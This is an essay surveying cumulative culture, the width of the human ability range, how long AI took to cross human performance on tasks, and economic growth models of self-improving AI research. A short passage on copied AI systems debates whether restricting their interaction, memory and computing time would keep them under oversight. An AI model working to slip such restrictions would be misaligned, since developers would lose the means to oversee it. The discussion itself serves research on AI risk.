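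Brains still matter, because both α and β depend on how people learn as well as on what they are learning. A species that imitates or remembers better will therefore have a lower critical number. A population of 1,000 learners can maintain skills for which α/β is at most about 7.5, while for a population of fifty the limit is about 4.5. If some change in the brain reduced the ratio for an important skill from 7.6 to 7.4, the larger population would start to improve a skill it had always been losing. A small genetic change could therefore have set off cumulative culture, much as Ngo suggested when discussing the accuracy of copying.

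Culture can also change brains. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean ones. Both lived in similar zoo conditions, but the Sumatrans were better at solving problems. This fits the idea that apes with more chances to learn from others evolve to be better at learning in general, including alone, though a comparison of two species can't rule out other causes. If our ancestors evolved in this way, it may be impossible to divide the human leap neatly between brains and culture.

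### Tasmania and the evidence from the past

Henrich developed the model to explain the history of Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, there were perhaps 4,000 Aboriginal Tasmanians. Since men and women did different work, and children and old people weren't learning new techniques, he estimates that each skill had 800 to 1,000 learners. The Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while the people across the strait on the Australian mainland had nearly all of these and hundreds more.

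At a site called Rocky Cape, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and fifteen for every bone tool 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then disappeared. Over the same period, stone tools became slightly finer. This fits the model, in which a fall in population can destroy a difficult skill while an easier one keeps improving.

The climate doesn't seem to explain why the Tasmanians had so few tools. Henrich compares them with hunter-gatherers in Tierra del Fuego, who lived in a similar cold maritime climate but stayed in contact with people to the north. The Fuegians had bows, fishing nets, barbed spears and sewn clothing.

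Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute almost all of this. They say that bone points are the only kind of artefact the Tasmanians are known to have given up, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. After giving them up, the Tasmanians still made woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, which are much harder to make. If they lost an easy skill and kept difficult ones, that is the opposite of what the model predicts.

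Vaesen and colleagues also reviewed eight studies that compared population size with at least one other possible cause of complex technology, such as the risk of running out of food. Six found no link between population size and complex technology after accounting for the other causes. The model also leaves out the fact that people who are losing a skill can practise more.

A more technical dispute concerns whom people copy. Vaesen and colleagues argue that children in small societies learn mostly from their parents, and that population size has no effect on skill if everyone does so. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, reply that the original paper already dealt with this. If people copy the best person only a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, the equation becomes

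Δz = p[−α + β(ε + ln N)]

With p at 0.1, skills improve or deteriorate a tenth as fast, but the critical number of learners stays the same.

The algebra is correct, but in this version children lose nothing on average when they copy their parents. If they lost as much as people who copy the best, the critical number would rise from 616 to about 380,000, with α/β at 7, half of all learning from parents and everything else in the equation unchanged. The real loss is probably in between, because children can watch their parents for years. Henrich and colleagues also cite field studies in which people learn from their parents first and later copy someone else who does better. These studies make the model more plausible, but the critical numbers remain very uncertain.

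Henrich and colleagues have a good answer to the four of the six negative studies that used census figures. The model is about the number of people who share knowledge, and a small tribe in close contact with its neighbours may belong to a much larger group of learners. But this makes the theory hard to test on the past, because nobody recorded how many people shared techniques in prehistory. They rely partly on laboratory experiments in which larger or better-connected groups built up more skill. They left the Tasmanian evidence for another paper.

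Tasmania therefore seems a weak example, and archaeology provides little support for the model's exact threshold. But the cultural account of the human leap requires only the more general claim that people with the same brains can achieve very different things depending on whom they learn from. The history of writing and schooling supports that claim whether or not population size explains what happened in Tasmania.

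### When tools became too complex for one inventor

Vinding's argument also requires that cumulative culture began in a single step that only humans took. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, looked for that step by counting the distinct stages in making stone tools. To estimate what one individual could invent, they used the tools of other primates, the efforts of inexperienced human toolmakers, and stones struck at random. These took one to six stages.

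Tools older than 1.8 million years were within that range. Those made between then and about 600,000 years ago took four to seven stages, so they were at most slightly above it. Later tools took five to eighteen. By then, toolmakers seem to have depended on techniques that none of them could have worked out alone. ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) adds that controlled fire, hearths and wooden structures also appear in the Middle Pleistocene, the period that includes this date. Cumulative culture may therefore be older than the split between Neanderthals and modern humans.

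Wood and fibre rarely survive, so earlier hominids may have had complicated techniques that left no trace. Brains were also growing during the Middle Pleistocene, so the date alone can't show whether better brains or better teaching came first.

If the date is roughly right, about 98 per cent of the time since cumulative culture began had passed before anyone farmed. Knowledge didn't grow explosively soon after it began to accumulate. This is consistent with Henrich's model, since progress is very slow when a population is only just above the critical number, and a drought or disease could push it below again.

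Other animals have since turned out to be less different from us than many researchers thought. In a experiment reported in 2024, van Leeuwen and colleagues gave 66 chimpanzees in Zambia three months to get peanuts out of a puzzle box. The chimpanzees had to hold a drawer open and put a ball in it, and none of them worked out how. The researchers then taught one chimpanzee in each of the two groups, and 14 others learned to do it.

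Bridges and colleagues found something similar in bumblebees the same year. To reach sugar water, a bee had to push one tab out of the way, for no reward, and then push another. Bees left alone with the box never solved it. The experimenters could train a bee only by temporarily rewarding the first push. Yet a third of the bees that watched a trained one learned both steps without that reward.

The chimpanzees and bees learned from others something they had failed to invent, which is an essential part of cumulative culture. But people supplied the invention in both experiments, and none of the animals improved it. The results suggest that this ability is not unique to humans, but they don't show that other animals can build up knowledge as people do.

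Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman argued, also in 2024, that human culture is distinctive because it is open-ended, not because it accumulates. Other animals accumulate some traditions, but the process stops, whereas nobody has found a point at which human culture can produce nothing new. They suggest that human culture is open-ended because people can keep track of long sequences of actions with goals inside other goals. If so, the cultural account still depends on a difference between human brains and those of other animals, perhaps the larger capacity for information that Cantlon and Piantadosi describe.

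Their distinction is useful for AI. A group of AI systems that passed improvements to each other would have cumulative culture in the ordinary sense, but it could still run out of improvements it was able to find.

### Whether AI has already taken the step

Vinding thinks two changes separated people from chimpanzees: people learned to represent the world in symbolic language, and they began to build on their ancestors' technology. He calls each a zero-to-one difference. Biologists, for example, could only once go from having no theory of evolution to having one, and later theories can only refine what they know. Similarly, people went from using no energy beyond their food to using hundreds of quintillions of joules a year. A future civilization may use far more, but it can't repeat the first step from nothing.

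Language models learn from human writing, so they start with much of the knowledge people have accumulated. On Vinding's view, they have already benefited from the change that made humans so much more powerful than apes, and there is no reason to expect another such jump when they reach human level. He thinks people who attribute the human leap to individual brains will overestimate what a better "brain" in a single machine could do, so he doubts that one AI system could suddenly pull far ahead of the rest of the world.

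He also doubts that future machines will be as far beyond our understanding as we are beyond a chimpanzee's. He quotes Hanson's reply to the claim that we would be like goldfish to them. Hanson argues that goldfish don't understand people because they apparently can't think abstractly at all, while people can, and already know a good deal about how minds work.

The opening post of *How Smart Are Humans?* uses a similar idea to question how wide the range of possible intelligence is. In its hypothetical, people are only one and a half times as intelligent as other primates but are the only ones with complex language. That might be enough to explain everything people have achieved. Orangutans with language but no extra intelligence might even outcompete humans without it over time. Space travel would then be little evidence of a wide range of intelligence, and AI might produce geniuses but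 nothing incomprehensible.

This is a good reason not to use the gap between chimpanzees and people to measure what a better brain can do, but a weaker reason to expect slow change. People in 1700 had already taken both of Vinding's steps, and the world economy has grown more than a hundredfold since then. In his terms that growth is only quantitative, not qualitative, but the distinction would matter little to someone who lived through that much growth in ten years.

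Vinding also describes the joint growth of knowledge and technology as "a story of recursive self-improvement". Better tools led to more knowledge, which led to better tools. If so, the world as a whole has been improving its ability to improve for thousands of years, and AI is joining a process that was already sustaining itself. AI could still make that process much faster, before or after reaching human level, by raising the multiplication factor, k, or by shortening the generation time.

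### Copies instead of pupils

Another participant in *How Smart Are Humans?* draws the opposite conclusion from the cultural account. If people owe their success to passing on knowledge, AI should have a much larger advantage, because it can pass on knowledge far better. Training a student to the level of an exceptionally accomplished person is notoriously difficult, but an accomplished mind that runs as software can be copied. The participant suggests that AI systems might even merge two minds, which would go much further than sharing information through language. As in Bostrom's argument about intelligence, people would have only a primitive form of whatever gave them their advantage, because with a better form they would have taken off earlier.

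Henrich's equation gives a rough idea of how much accurate copying could matter. With 1,000 learners, β at 1 and α at 7, average skill rises by about 0.5 per generation. If α falls to zero, so that nothing is lost in copying, it rises by about 7.5, fifteen times as much. Even a single learner then improves on average, so there is no critical number of learners. With α still at zero, increasing the population from 1,000 to a million less than doubles the rate. In this model, an AI population would therefore gain much more from perfect copying than from enormous size. Its generations could also be far shorter than ours.

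Exact copies do not vary, however. In Henrich's model, perfect copying makes both α and β zero, so nothing is lost but nothing improves. Developers would have to train the copies differently to create variety, as they might with copies of one researcher, and then copy whichever did best. The equation also assumes that improvements never get harder to find, so it cannot show how long such progress could last.

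Copying a model's weights spreads only what training has put into them. If one copy finds a better method while doing a job, the others don't automatically gain it. The copy can write the method down for them, much as people do, or developers can include it in further training. Written notes leave room for misunderstanding, and further training takes time and computing power and can make a model worse at other things. AI can share what it learns faster and more exactly than people can, but it may still take an experiment to find out whether something is worth sharing.

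Being able to copy an AI doesn't put the threshold at human level either, since copies help only if some can find improvements that the others can build on. How capable each copy must be depends on how hard the problems are, how well the copies divide the work, and how much people help.

The opening post's writer argues in the discussion that an advantage in sharing would be easier to control than an advantage in intelligence, because developers could use many copies for work without letting them interact freely, and could also restrict their memory and computing time. The participant who favoured copying replies that a group of AIs far cleverer than any group of people would be as hard to oversee as a single system of that ability. Both could be right, since the restrictions would have to be in place before the copies became such a group, and a developer who kept them in place would lose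 much of the benefit of copies learning from each other.

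## How wide the range of human ability is, and whether human level is special

The fact that AI can be copied is no reason to put the threshold at human level, and Walsh doubts that there is any other reason to put it there. He was responding to Nick Bostrom, who predicted in 2002 that human-level AI would quickly lead to something more intelligent, and that the period when people and machines were roughly matched would "likely be brief".

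In his reply, Walsh expects AI to show that human intelligence is nothing special, just as Copernicus showed that the universe doesn't revolve around the earth and Darwin showed that people differ little from apes. Our intelligence lies on a wide spectrum that runs from cockroaches through mice to people, and Walsh sees no reason why rapid growth should begin at our place on it.

He adds that human intelligence spans a range. Predictions of runaway growth often leave unclear whether a machine has to pass the average person or the most intelligent person who ever lived. IQ scores can't measure the gap between them, because they only rank people. A score of 145 puts someone near the top whether they are slightly or vastly more able than the average person.

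The lesson from Copernicus has limits, because a place can be ordinary in one way and special in another. The earth isn't at the centre of the universe, but it is the only planet known to have life. People are also the only species known to build computers, although Walsh thinks it is circular to conclude from this that we are clever enough to start runaway growth. He allows that some level of intelligence may be a tipping point, and argues only about where it lies.

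Walsh's argument is stronger if the range of human intelligence is narrow. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1,000 on some scale of intelligence. If everyone falls between 90 and 100, there is a 1 per cent chance that the threshold lies within the human range. If people are spread between 100 and 600, the chance is 50 per cent.

Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, answer Walsh with the physicist Max Tegmark's point that an AI might develop much faster than people because it could redesign its own hardware as well as its software. But a machine would have this advantage as soon as it could design a better program or chip, and it could reach that point well below human level.

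### Whether people are all much alike

Yudkowsky and Bostrom picture the human range as narrow. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* describes a diagram that Yudkowsky defends, in which the "village idiot" and Einstein are almost next to each other on the scale of possible minds. Vinding gives a numerical version in which rats score 30, chimpanzees 60, the village idiot 90, the average person 98 and Einstein 100.

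If AI gained ten points a year on this scale, it would take three years to get from rat to chimpanzee and three more to reach the least intelligent person. It would reach Einstein's level a year later, and about ten weeks of that year would be spent getting from the average person to Einstein.

The main reason for this picture is that human brains are nearly identical compared with the brains of other animals. Katja Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, argues that this is very little evidence about how hard it is to design a better mind. She imagines a yard of rocket cars that all look the same. Some can reach a few hundred miles an hour, while others barely move because a part such as the fuel tank is broken. A mechanic could fix one of the slow cars in an afternoon. But someone who had built a car from scratch, and had only just matched the speed of the broken ones,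 might be two centuries of engineering away from the fast ones.

Grace thinks people may differ in a similar way. New harmful mutations appear in every generation, and natural selection gradually removes them. If many of them affect the brain, people will vary widely in intelligence even though they share the same design. This would be true whether the design was easy or hard to improve, so we can't use the variation to predict how quickly engineers will get AI from one end of the human range to the other.

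Grace's most extreme example is a dead person, whose brain can closely resemble a living one. AI became more capable than dead people years ago, but it didn't then quickly surpass living people. A commenter objected that a dead brain lacks electrical activity, which is the most important thing. Grace replied that this was her point, since brains with similar structures can differ in ways the structure doesn't show.

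The commenter also objected that computers might quickly become better examples of the same design, and this objection seems stronger. Grace answered that the best AI is by definition the best anyone has managed to design, so it would be strange to have a good design and only broken examples of it. This answer deals well with faulty examples but less well with small ones. Developers have often improved language models by training much the same design with more data and computing power, and a model may be small only because nobody has yet paid for a larger one.

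Grace's argument removes a reason for thinking the range is narrow, but it doesn't show that the range is wide. AI Impacts argues that it is wide by pointing to how much people's results differ. A 1957 study found that the best researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. The fastest runners run a mile four times as fast as mediocre ones.

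These figures partly measure training, effort and the difficulty of the test. AI Impacts also compares the human range only with what lies below it, and leaves open how much lies above. A range that looks wide to people can still be narrow for a machine. For example, a sprinter may run 100 metres twice as fast as a mediocre runner, but an accelerating car passes both speeds within about two seconds.

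Similar brains could also give very different results at chess because the game is a recent invention. A brain that evolved for finding food and living in groups may be so poorly suited to it that most people use only a small part of their capacity when they play. But this wouldn't explain why people also differ so much at driving, which relies on much older abilities such as seeing and moving. Self-driving cars seem to have spent years between the worst human drivers and the best, perhaps partly because they were much better than people at some parts of the task, such as reacting quickly, and much worse at others, such as coping with unusual conditions.

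People might also be so far above other animals that even modest variation among people is large by comparison. Suppose a mouse scores 5, a chimpanzee 15, and people between 60 and 240. An AI that gained five points a year would go from mouse to chimpanzee level in two years and reach the least able people nine years later, but would then need 36 years to pass the most able. That slow crossing is somewhat comforting, but the same assumption implies that evolution multiplied intelligence many times over in a few million years by modifying an ape's brain, so engineers might find it easy to go much further.

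### How long machines took to pass people

Past cases in which AI crossed the human range offer a more direct test. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts in 1957, when a program apparently played at a rating of about 800, which is beginner level. In 1997, the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Winning a match doesn't prove that a machine is the stronger player overall, so AI Impacts counts up to 2006, when the best program's rating of 2902 passed the best human's 2851. By that measure the crossing took 49 years, although the 1957 rating comes from a graph with no stated source.

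The time AI takes to cross the human range depends on how fast the technology improves as well as on how wide the range is. Vinding says the progress from beating a novice to beating Kasparov included a millionfold increase in computing power. That is about twenty doublings, or one every two years. If a chess program's strength depended only on computing power, and developers had increased computing power tenfold every year, the same progress would have taken six years.

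Vinding also uses chess to argue the reverse of Yudkowsky's picture. The highest human rating is 2882, and estimates put the best possible player at around 3600, so the best human is about 700 points below perfection but more than 2,000 above a novice. However, ratings depend on results, and two nearly perfect players would mostly draw, so ratings can't show much difference between them. AI research also has no known ceiling like the one perfect play sets in chess.

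AI Impacts and its researchers have measured how long AI took to cross the human range on other tasks. The table draws on AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) and Grace's companion study, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020). Korzekwa (2020) covers StarCraft, a fast strategy video game. AI Impacts also studied diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and ImageNet (AI Impacts, 2020), a test of recognising what is in a photograph.

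| Task | From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | Superhuman, 1994 | About 38 |
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Superhuman, 2006 | About 49 |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Superhuman, 2017 | Over 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner, 1998 | High professional, 2018 | About 20 |
| Detecting diabetic retinopathy | Just below expert | Expert | About 10 |
| ImageNet | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 |

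The last two rows cover only part of the human range, yet one of them took ten years. But even when machines take a long time to cross the human range, they can cross the last part quickly. No Go program had beaten a professional in an even game before late 2015, and less than two years later, in May 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked player. Someone who followed only games against professionals would have seen just this fast part.

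The table probably leaves out the fastest crossings of the human range. Electronic computers could multiply long numbers faster than any person almost as soon as they existed, so nobody held contests to track their progress. AI Impacts acknowledges that its best-documented cases are board games and that it hasn't properly investigated arithmetic. The table is good evidence that AI doesn't always cross the human range very quickly, but weaker evidence about how long the crossing will take in AI research.

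### Why a test score is not a human level

Recent tests suggest much faster progress. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems. The news outlet QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that the best score rose from about 5 per cent when the test came out in July 2025 to 97.6 per cent in September 2026. The later score is for a corrected set of 43 problems, down from the original 50.

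ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can figure out how unfamiliar games work. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, the best score was 0.5 per cent when the test came out in March 2026. By September it was 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, the program that connects a model to the test. *Technical Performance*, an overview by Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, reports that tests meant to stay hard for years generally last only months.

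Neither rise shows how quickly AI crossed the human range. An average person would score about zero on FrontierMath Tier 4, so even the early scores were above that level. But people can solve every game in ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra achieved both of the September scores, so the same model could solve problems that most mathematicians could not and still fell short on these games. It also scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with another harness that included features designed by OpenAI, so the score depends on the harness as well as the model.

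Steady progress can also look like a jump. The chance that a system solves a problem often follows an S-shaped curve as its ability rises. If all the problems on a test are about equally hard and ability rises by the same amount every three months, the score might go from 5 per cent to 12, 27, 50, 73, 88 and 95. Nearly all the rise in the score would happen within eighteen months, even though ability had been rising at the same rate for years before.

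Comparisons with human scores depend on which people took the test. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, people who had or were working towards a PhD in the relevant subject got 81 per cent right in one study and 70 per cent in another. People who had or were working towards PhDs in other subjects got 22 per cent. The test's designers chose questions that experts could answer and most non-experts couldn't, which explains some of this gap.

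*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing such comparisons with a scale based on everyone in the world. A question's level is −log_B(p), where p is the share of people who would answer it correctly and B is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, a question that 1 person in 10 could answer is at level 1, and a question that 1 in 1,000 could answer is at level 3. A question that only one of the world's eight billion people could answer would be at level 9.9. The human range on this scale is almost ten levels wide, so "human level" is meaningless unless someone specifies which level.

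Romero and colleagues use separate scales for abilities such as reasoning and comprehension, and find that AI ranks higher against people in knowledge than in other abilities. But nobody has tested a representative sample of the world's population, so they use a language model to estimate the world's results from those of a known group, such as schoolchildren. They could check this method only by using part of a tested group to predict the results of the whole group.

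The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab compared AI with several groups of people by putting the people's scores on technical and scientific tests onto a scale that already ranked AI models. One group, "skilled generalists", consisted of well-educated people without expertise in the subject of the test.

| Human group | Estimated ability | When AI reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 0.55 | Late 2022 |
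| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Early 2024 |
| Expert in the subject | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Group of experts | 2.97 | Not yet reached |
| Top performer | 4.53 | October 2027 (projected) |

Top performers are as far above experts as experts are above the average person. If the projection is right, AI will have taken about five years to go from the average person's level to a top performer's. That is much faster than in chess but far slower than the ten weeks it would take if the human range were narrow. The strongest model in the comparison was GPT-5, from August 2025, so the projection leaves out more than a year of newer models.

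The human figures are also very rough. Most groups have only two to four results, and one result for skilled generalists came from a single PhD student. The lab left out 8 of its 38 tests because people find them easy and AI has found them hard. With those tests included, the average person scored above the experts, mainly because average people had taken many of the easy tests and experts had taken mostly hard ones. A commenter objected that average people still have jobs, so AI can't have surpassed them in every sense. The lab agreed that matching experts on a test doesn't mean AI can replace them at work.

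In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that better data won't solve this problem, because no single scale of intelligence is the right one. Suppose a system scores 300 at programming and 40 at dealing with people, and the average person scores 100 at both. If both abilities count equally, the system's average is 170. If programming counts for a tenth of the total, its average is 66. Whether the system is above or below human level depends on how the abilities are weighted, and no fact about the system determines which weights are right.

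This makes it hard to say when AI in general reaches human level, but the difficulty matters less for self-improvement. Some abilities contribute more to AI research than others, so researchers could in principle measure how much each one helps and weight it accordingly.

### Jumps without a threshold in intelligence

The effects of AI could change abruptly near human level even if there is nothing special about intelligence at that level. A steadily improving technology can suddenly become much more valuable once it passes a certain point, as boats do when they become good enough to reach the next island.

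AI Impacts doubts that such payoff thresholds cause many jumps, and uses a hypothetical example to explain why. Suppose that guns are a hundred times as useful if their bullets travel slightly faster than 500 metres a second, and that current guns reach only 100. Manufacturers will then be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to pass 500. Buyers will get a much better gun at a much higher price, so value for money will barely change even though speed jumps. Nuclear weapons may be a real example, because explosive power per kilogram jumped but it's not obvious that explosive power per dollar did.

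The argument assumes that manufacturers know where the threshold is. Nobody knows what level of ability would take the multiplication factor, k, past one, so AI developers can't work out how much the last step is worth. A better gun also doesn't help to design the next one, whereas an AI that took k past one would lead to further improvements beyond the one its developers had paid for. The argument is therefore less convincing for self-improving AI than for most other technologies.

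AI Impacts also considers the argument that, because human workers are everywhere in the economy, a machine competing with them might suddenly become far more valuable when it went from slightly worse than them to slightly better. The group replies that workers vary widely in skill and that a machine will overtake them at some tasks before others. The group would reconsider if the human range turned out to be very narrow in some ability that matters almost everywhere.

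Even if all workers were identical, the gain from AI passing human level would be small at first. Suppose an AI costs the same as a researcher and goes from doing 1 per cent less work than the researcher to doing 1 per cent more. A laboratory might replace its whole staff, but it would get only 1 per cent more research done. If the AI were much cheaper than a researcher, the laboratory would usually have had reason to start using it before it was as good.

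Uneven skills could also cause a jump. A machine can't fully replace a person until it is good enough at every part of the job, and by then it may be far better at some parts. For example, once self-driving cars are safe enough to use everywhere, they might be much better than people at noticing bicycles, so cycling could suddenly become safer. AI Impacts replies that people can often use a machine's strengths before it can do the whole job, as drivers do with computer navigation. But it accepts that some strengths are hard to use this way, since a computer's speed doesn't help someone steering by hand. Speed might not help in AI research either, if people had to check everything a fast but unreliable system did.

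### What a narrow range would change

AI would cross a narrow human range sooner, but that wouldn't make self-improvement sustain itself. Suppose AI gains ten points a year while k stays at 0.5. It would cross a range ten points wide in one year and a range 300 points wide in thirty. In both cases, k is still 0.5 when AI passes the top of the range, so progress will stop if people stop working on it.

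The width of the human range matters more to someone who already believes there is a threshold within it. If the range is narrow, AI will reach the level of an average person and that of an expert researcher at almost the same time, so it hardly matters which level self-improvement requires. If it is wide, the two dates may be years apart. According to the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's figures, AI matched experts more than two years after it matched average people.

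A wide range of human ability also doesn't guarantee that AI will cross it slowly. People did all the research in the cases that AI Impacts timed, and the group warns that those times would be a poor guide if AI began to improve itself. It notes that people usually expect self-improvement to start once AI is human-level at some tasks, such as AI development, which may be well before anyone considers it human-level in general. If AI began to improve itself ten years into a crossing that would otherwise take thirty, the remaining twenty years of progress could take far less time.

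## When AI research becomes self-sustaining

If AI can begin to improve itself before it reaches human-level general intelligence, the threshold may lie in AI research as a whole rather than in AI's general ability. Economists have a model of research whose results contribute to further research, and several recent papers apply it to AI.

### The standard growth model

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995 to describe technological progress in general. As Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, it starts from this equation:

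progress = δ × (research labour)^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of the technology, which for AI usually means efficiency, or how much useful work a given amount of computing power can do. Progress is how much A rises in a given time, and the constant δ (delta) reflects how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them try the same ideas or get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.25 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of A takes 19 per cent longer than the one before. A fixed number of researchers therefore can't keep growth steady. Jones argued that growth had been steady because better technology had supported a growing population, which supplied more researchers.

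AI could supply more researchers much faster than population growth does. Suppose AI does all the research labour. The amount of labour is then the computing power available to run it, C, multiplied by its efficiency, A. When A doubles, a laboratory can run twice as many artificial researchers on the same computers. Replacing research labour with C × A gives

progress = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

The growth exponent, r, is the power of A in this equation, so r = 1 + λ − β. If λ is larger than β, r is above one and growth accelerates even if the laboratory buys no more computers, but if λ is smaller, growth slows down.

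Suppose the first doubling takes a year. If λ − β is 0.2, each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the last. If λ − β is −0.2, each takes 15 per cent longer. The table shows how many years it takes to reach different levels of efficiency.

| Number of doublings | Total gain, about | λ − β = 0.2 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 times | 3.9 years | 5 years | 6.7 years |
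| 10 | 1,000 times | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 20 | 1 million times | 7.2 years | 20 years | 101 years |
| 30 | 1 billion times | 7.6 years | 30 years | 424 years |

A small difference between λ and β has little effect over the first few doublings but a large effect later. In the last column, progress never stops completely, but it becomes so slow that the loop has effectively ended.

Other authors use the ratio λ/β, written r, which we can call the returns ratio. It is above one exactly when the growth exponent is. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the growth exponent is 1.1 and the returns ratio is 1.2. The returns ratio is easier to estimate because it is the number of times A doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. It resembles the multiplication factor, k, if we count improvements in doublings.

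In this model, whether AI passes a threshold depends on who does the research. The exponent is 1 − β with a fixed human staff and rises to 1 + λ − β when AI takes over all the labour. Becoming more efficient doesn't take AI past a threshold, since r is the same at every value of A.

The model also leaves out intelligence. Ord points out that it describes an explosion in the amount of labour, because A measures only how many artificial researchers the computers can run. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent whenever that would help more.

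### Why the model's infinity is not a prediction

When λ − β is 0.2, infinitely many doublings would take about 7.7 years in total, so the equation, taken literally, implies that AI becomes infinitely efficient after 7.7 years. The hundredth doubling would take about 35 seconds, which is very little time to think of an improvement, let alone test it.

People have made this kind of forecast before. Thorstad recalls a 1960 model by Heinz von Foerster and colleagues, which fitted past world population growth and implied that the population would become infinite by 2026. The population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but then its growth rate fell, and the United Nations now expects it to level off at around 11 billion.

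Ord doubts that anyone who works with such models believes in the infinite endpoint. He compares the models to exponential ones, which can describe the early part of a process very well even though something eventually slows it down. If AI improved a billionfold before reaching a limit, an equation that was right up to that point would have been very useful.

AI might stop improving far below the highest possible intelligence because of the design of its chips, the neural networks it uses, or a lack of data on some subjects. Two intelligence explosions could therefore end at very different levels.

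In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) try to estimate how much more efficient AI training could become. They suppose that training the first AI able to do all AI research takes about ten thousand times as much computation as a human brain uses in thirty years of learning, so matching the brain would make training about ten thousand times as efficient. They expect further gains because the brain learns from little data, much of it irrelevant to any particular job, and has to work within biological limits. Altogether they allow for between six and sixteen tenfold improvements. Even the lower figure is a millionfold gain, though they admit that much of the estimate is guesswork.

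### How short a round of improvement can get

The equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every tiny gain immediately helped produce the next. In practice, each round has a generation time, because a laboratory has to design, train and deploy a better AI before that AI can help build the next one.

Ord shows that growth in steps behaves very differently from continuous growth. If AI starts at level 1 and in each round gains the square of its current level, it goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and more than 3 million. If every round takes six months, it reaches this last level in two and a half years, and its level remains finite at every later date. Under the continuous version of the same rule, the level becomes infinite after six months.

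AI can only become infinitely intelligent by a certain date if it completes infinitely many rounds of improvement before then, so the time each round takes must shrink towards zero quickly enough to keep the total finite. If the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit and AI never becomes infinitely intelligent, however much it gains each round. If each round takes half as long as the last, as in Chalmers's example of ever faster designers, all the rounds fit into a fixed period, and AI can pass every level even if it gains only one point per round.

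The generation time seems very unlikely to shrink to zero. Ord notes that rewriting the program around a language model takes seconds, while designing a better training process takes months and developing a new way to print chips can take decades. The fastest of these changes affect only a small part of what makes AI better at research. An AI that kept rewriting the program around itself would probably soon run out of useful changes unless someone also improved the model.

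He therefore expects growth to go through several phases. While people do the research, AI improves at a steady percentage rate. As AI takes over, the rounds get shorter and the growth rate rises. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles at a steady, much higher rate, then slows as AI approaches some limit. Only the second phase resembles the accelerating column in the table.

Laboratories can use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs instead of making models more capable. Davidson and Houlden simulated this. In a typical case, the speed of progress doubled after six doublings of software instead of five, and their overall results barely changed. But they assume that laboratories can keep shortening training as long as progress keeps accelerating, whereas Ord expects training times to reach a minimum.

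His result has little bearing on whether an intelligence explosion would be dangerous. Even if AI research only became ten times as fast and stayed at that speed, it would make a decade of progress every year.

### Whether ideas get harder to find too quickly

Thorstad thinks AI research will slow down long before it could become self-sustaining. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. People catch the easiest fish first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 per cent, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.

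He expects artificial researchers to face the same difficulty, because the easy discoveries run out no matter who makes them. AI may be better than people at keeping track of a large body of knowledge, which would help a little. But even a modest decline in returns adds up over many rounds of self-improvement, so he doubts that AI can improve itself by many orders of magnitude.

The growth model already includes this effect as β. Thorstad says in a footnote that his claim is about what a fixed amount of research achieves, but in the model the amount of research keeps rising because better AI supplies more of it. To show that growth will slow, he would need to show that ideas get harder to find too quickly for the growing supply of artificial researchers to compensate.

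One of his own examples suggests how large that difference can be. According to the economists he cites, the research effort needed to double the number of transistors on a chip rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, or just over four doublings. If the number of transistors doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times over that period. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of the number of transistors, a returns ratio well above one. So ideas can get much harder to find without getting harder fast enough to stop acceleration. Chips might still not have improved explosively if AI had designed them, because somebody has to build the factories, which keep getting more expensive.

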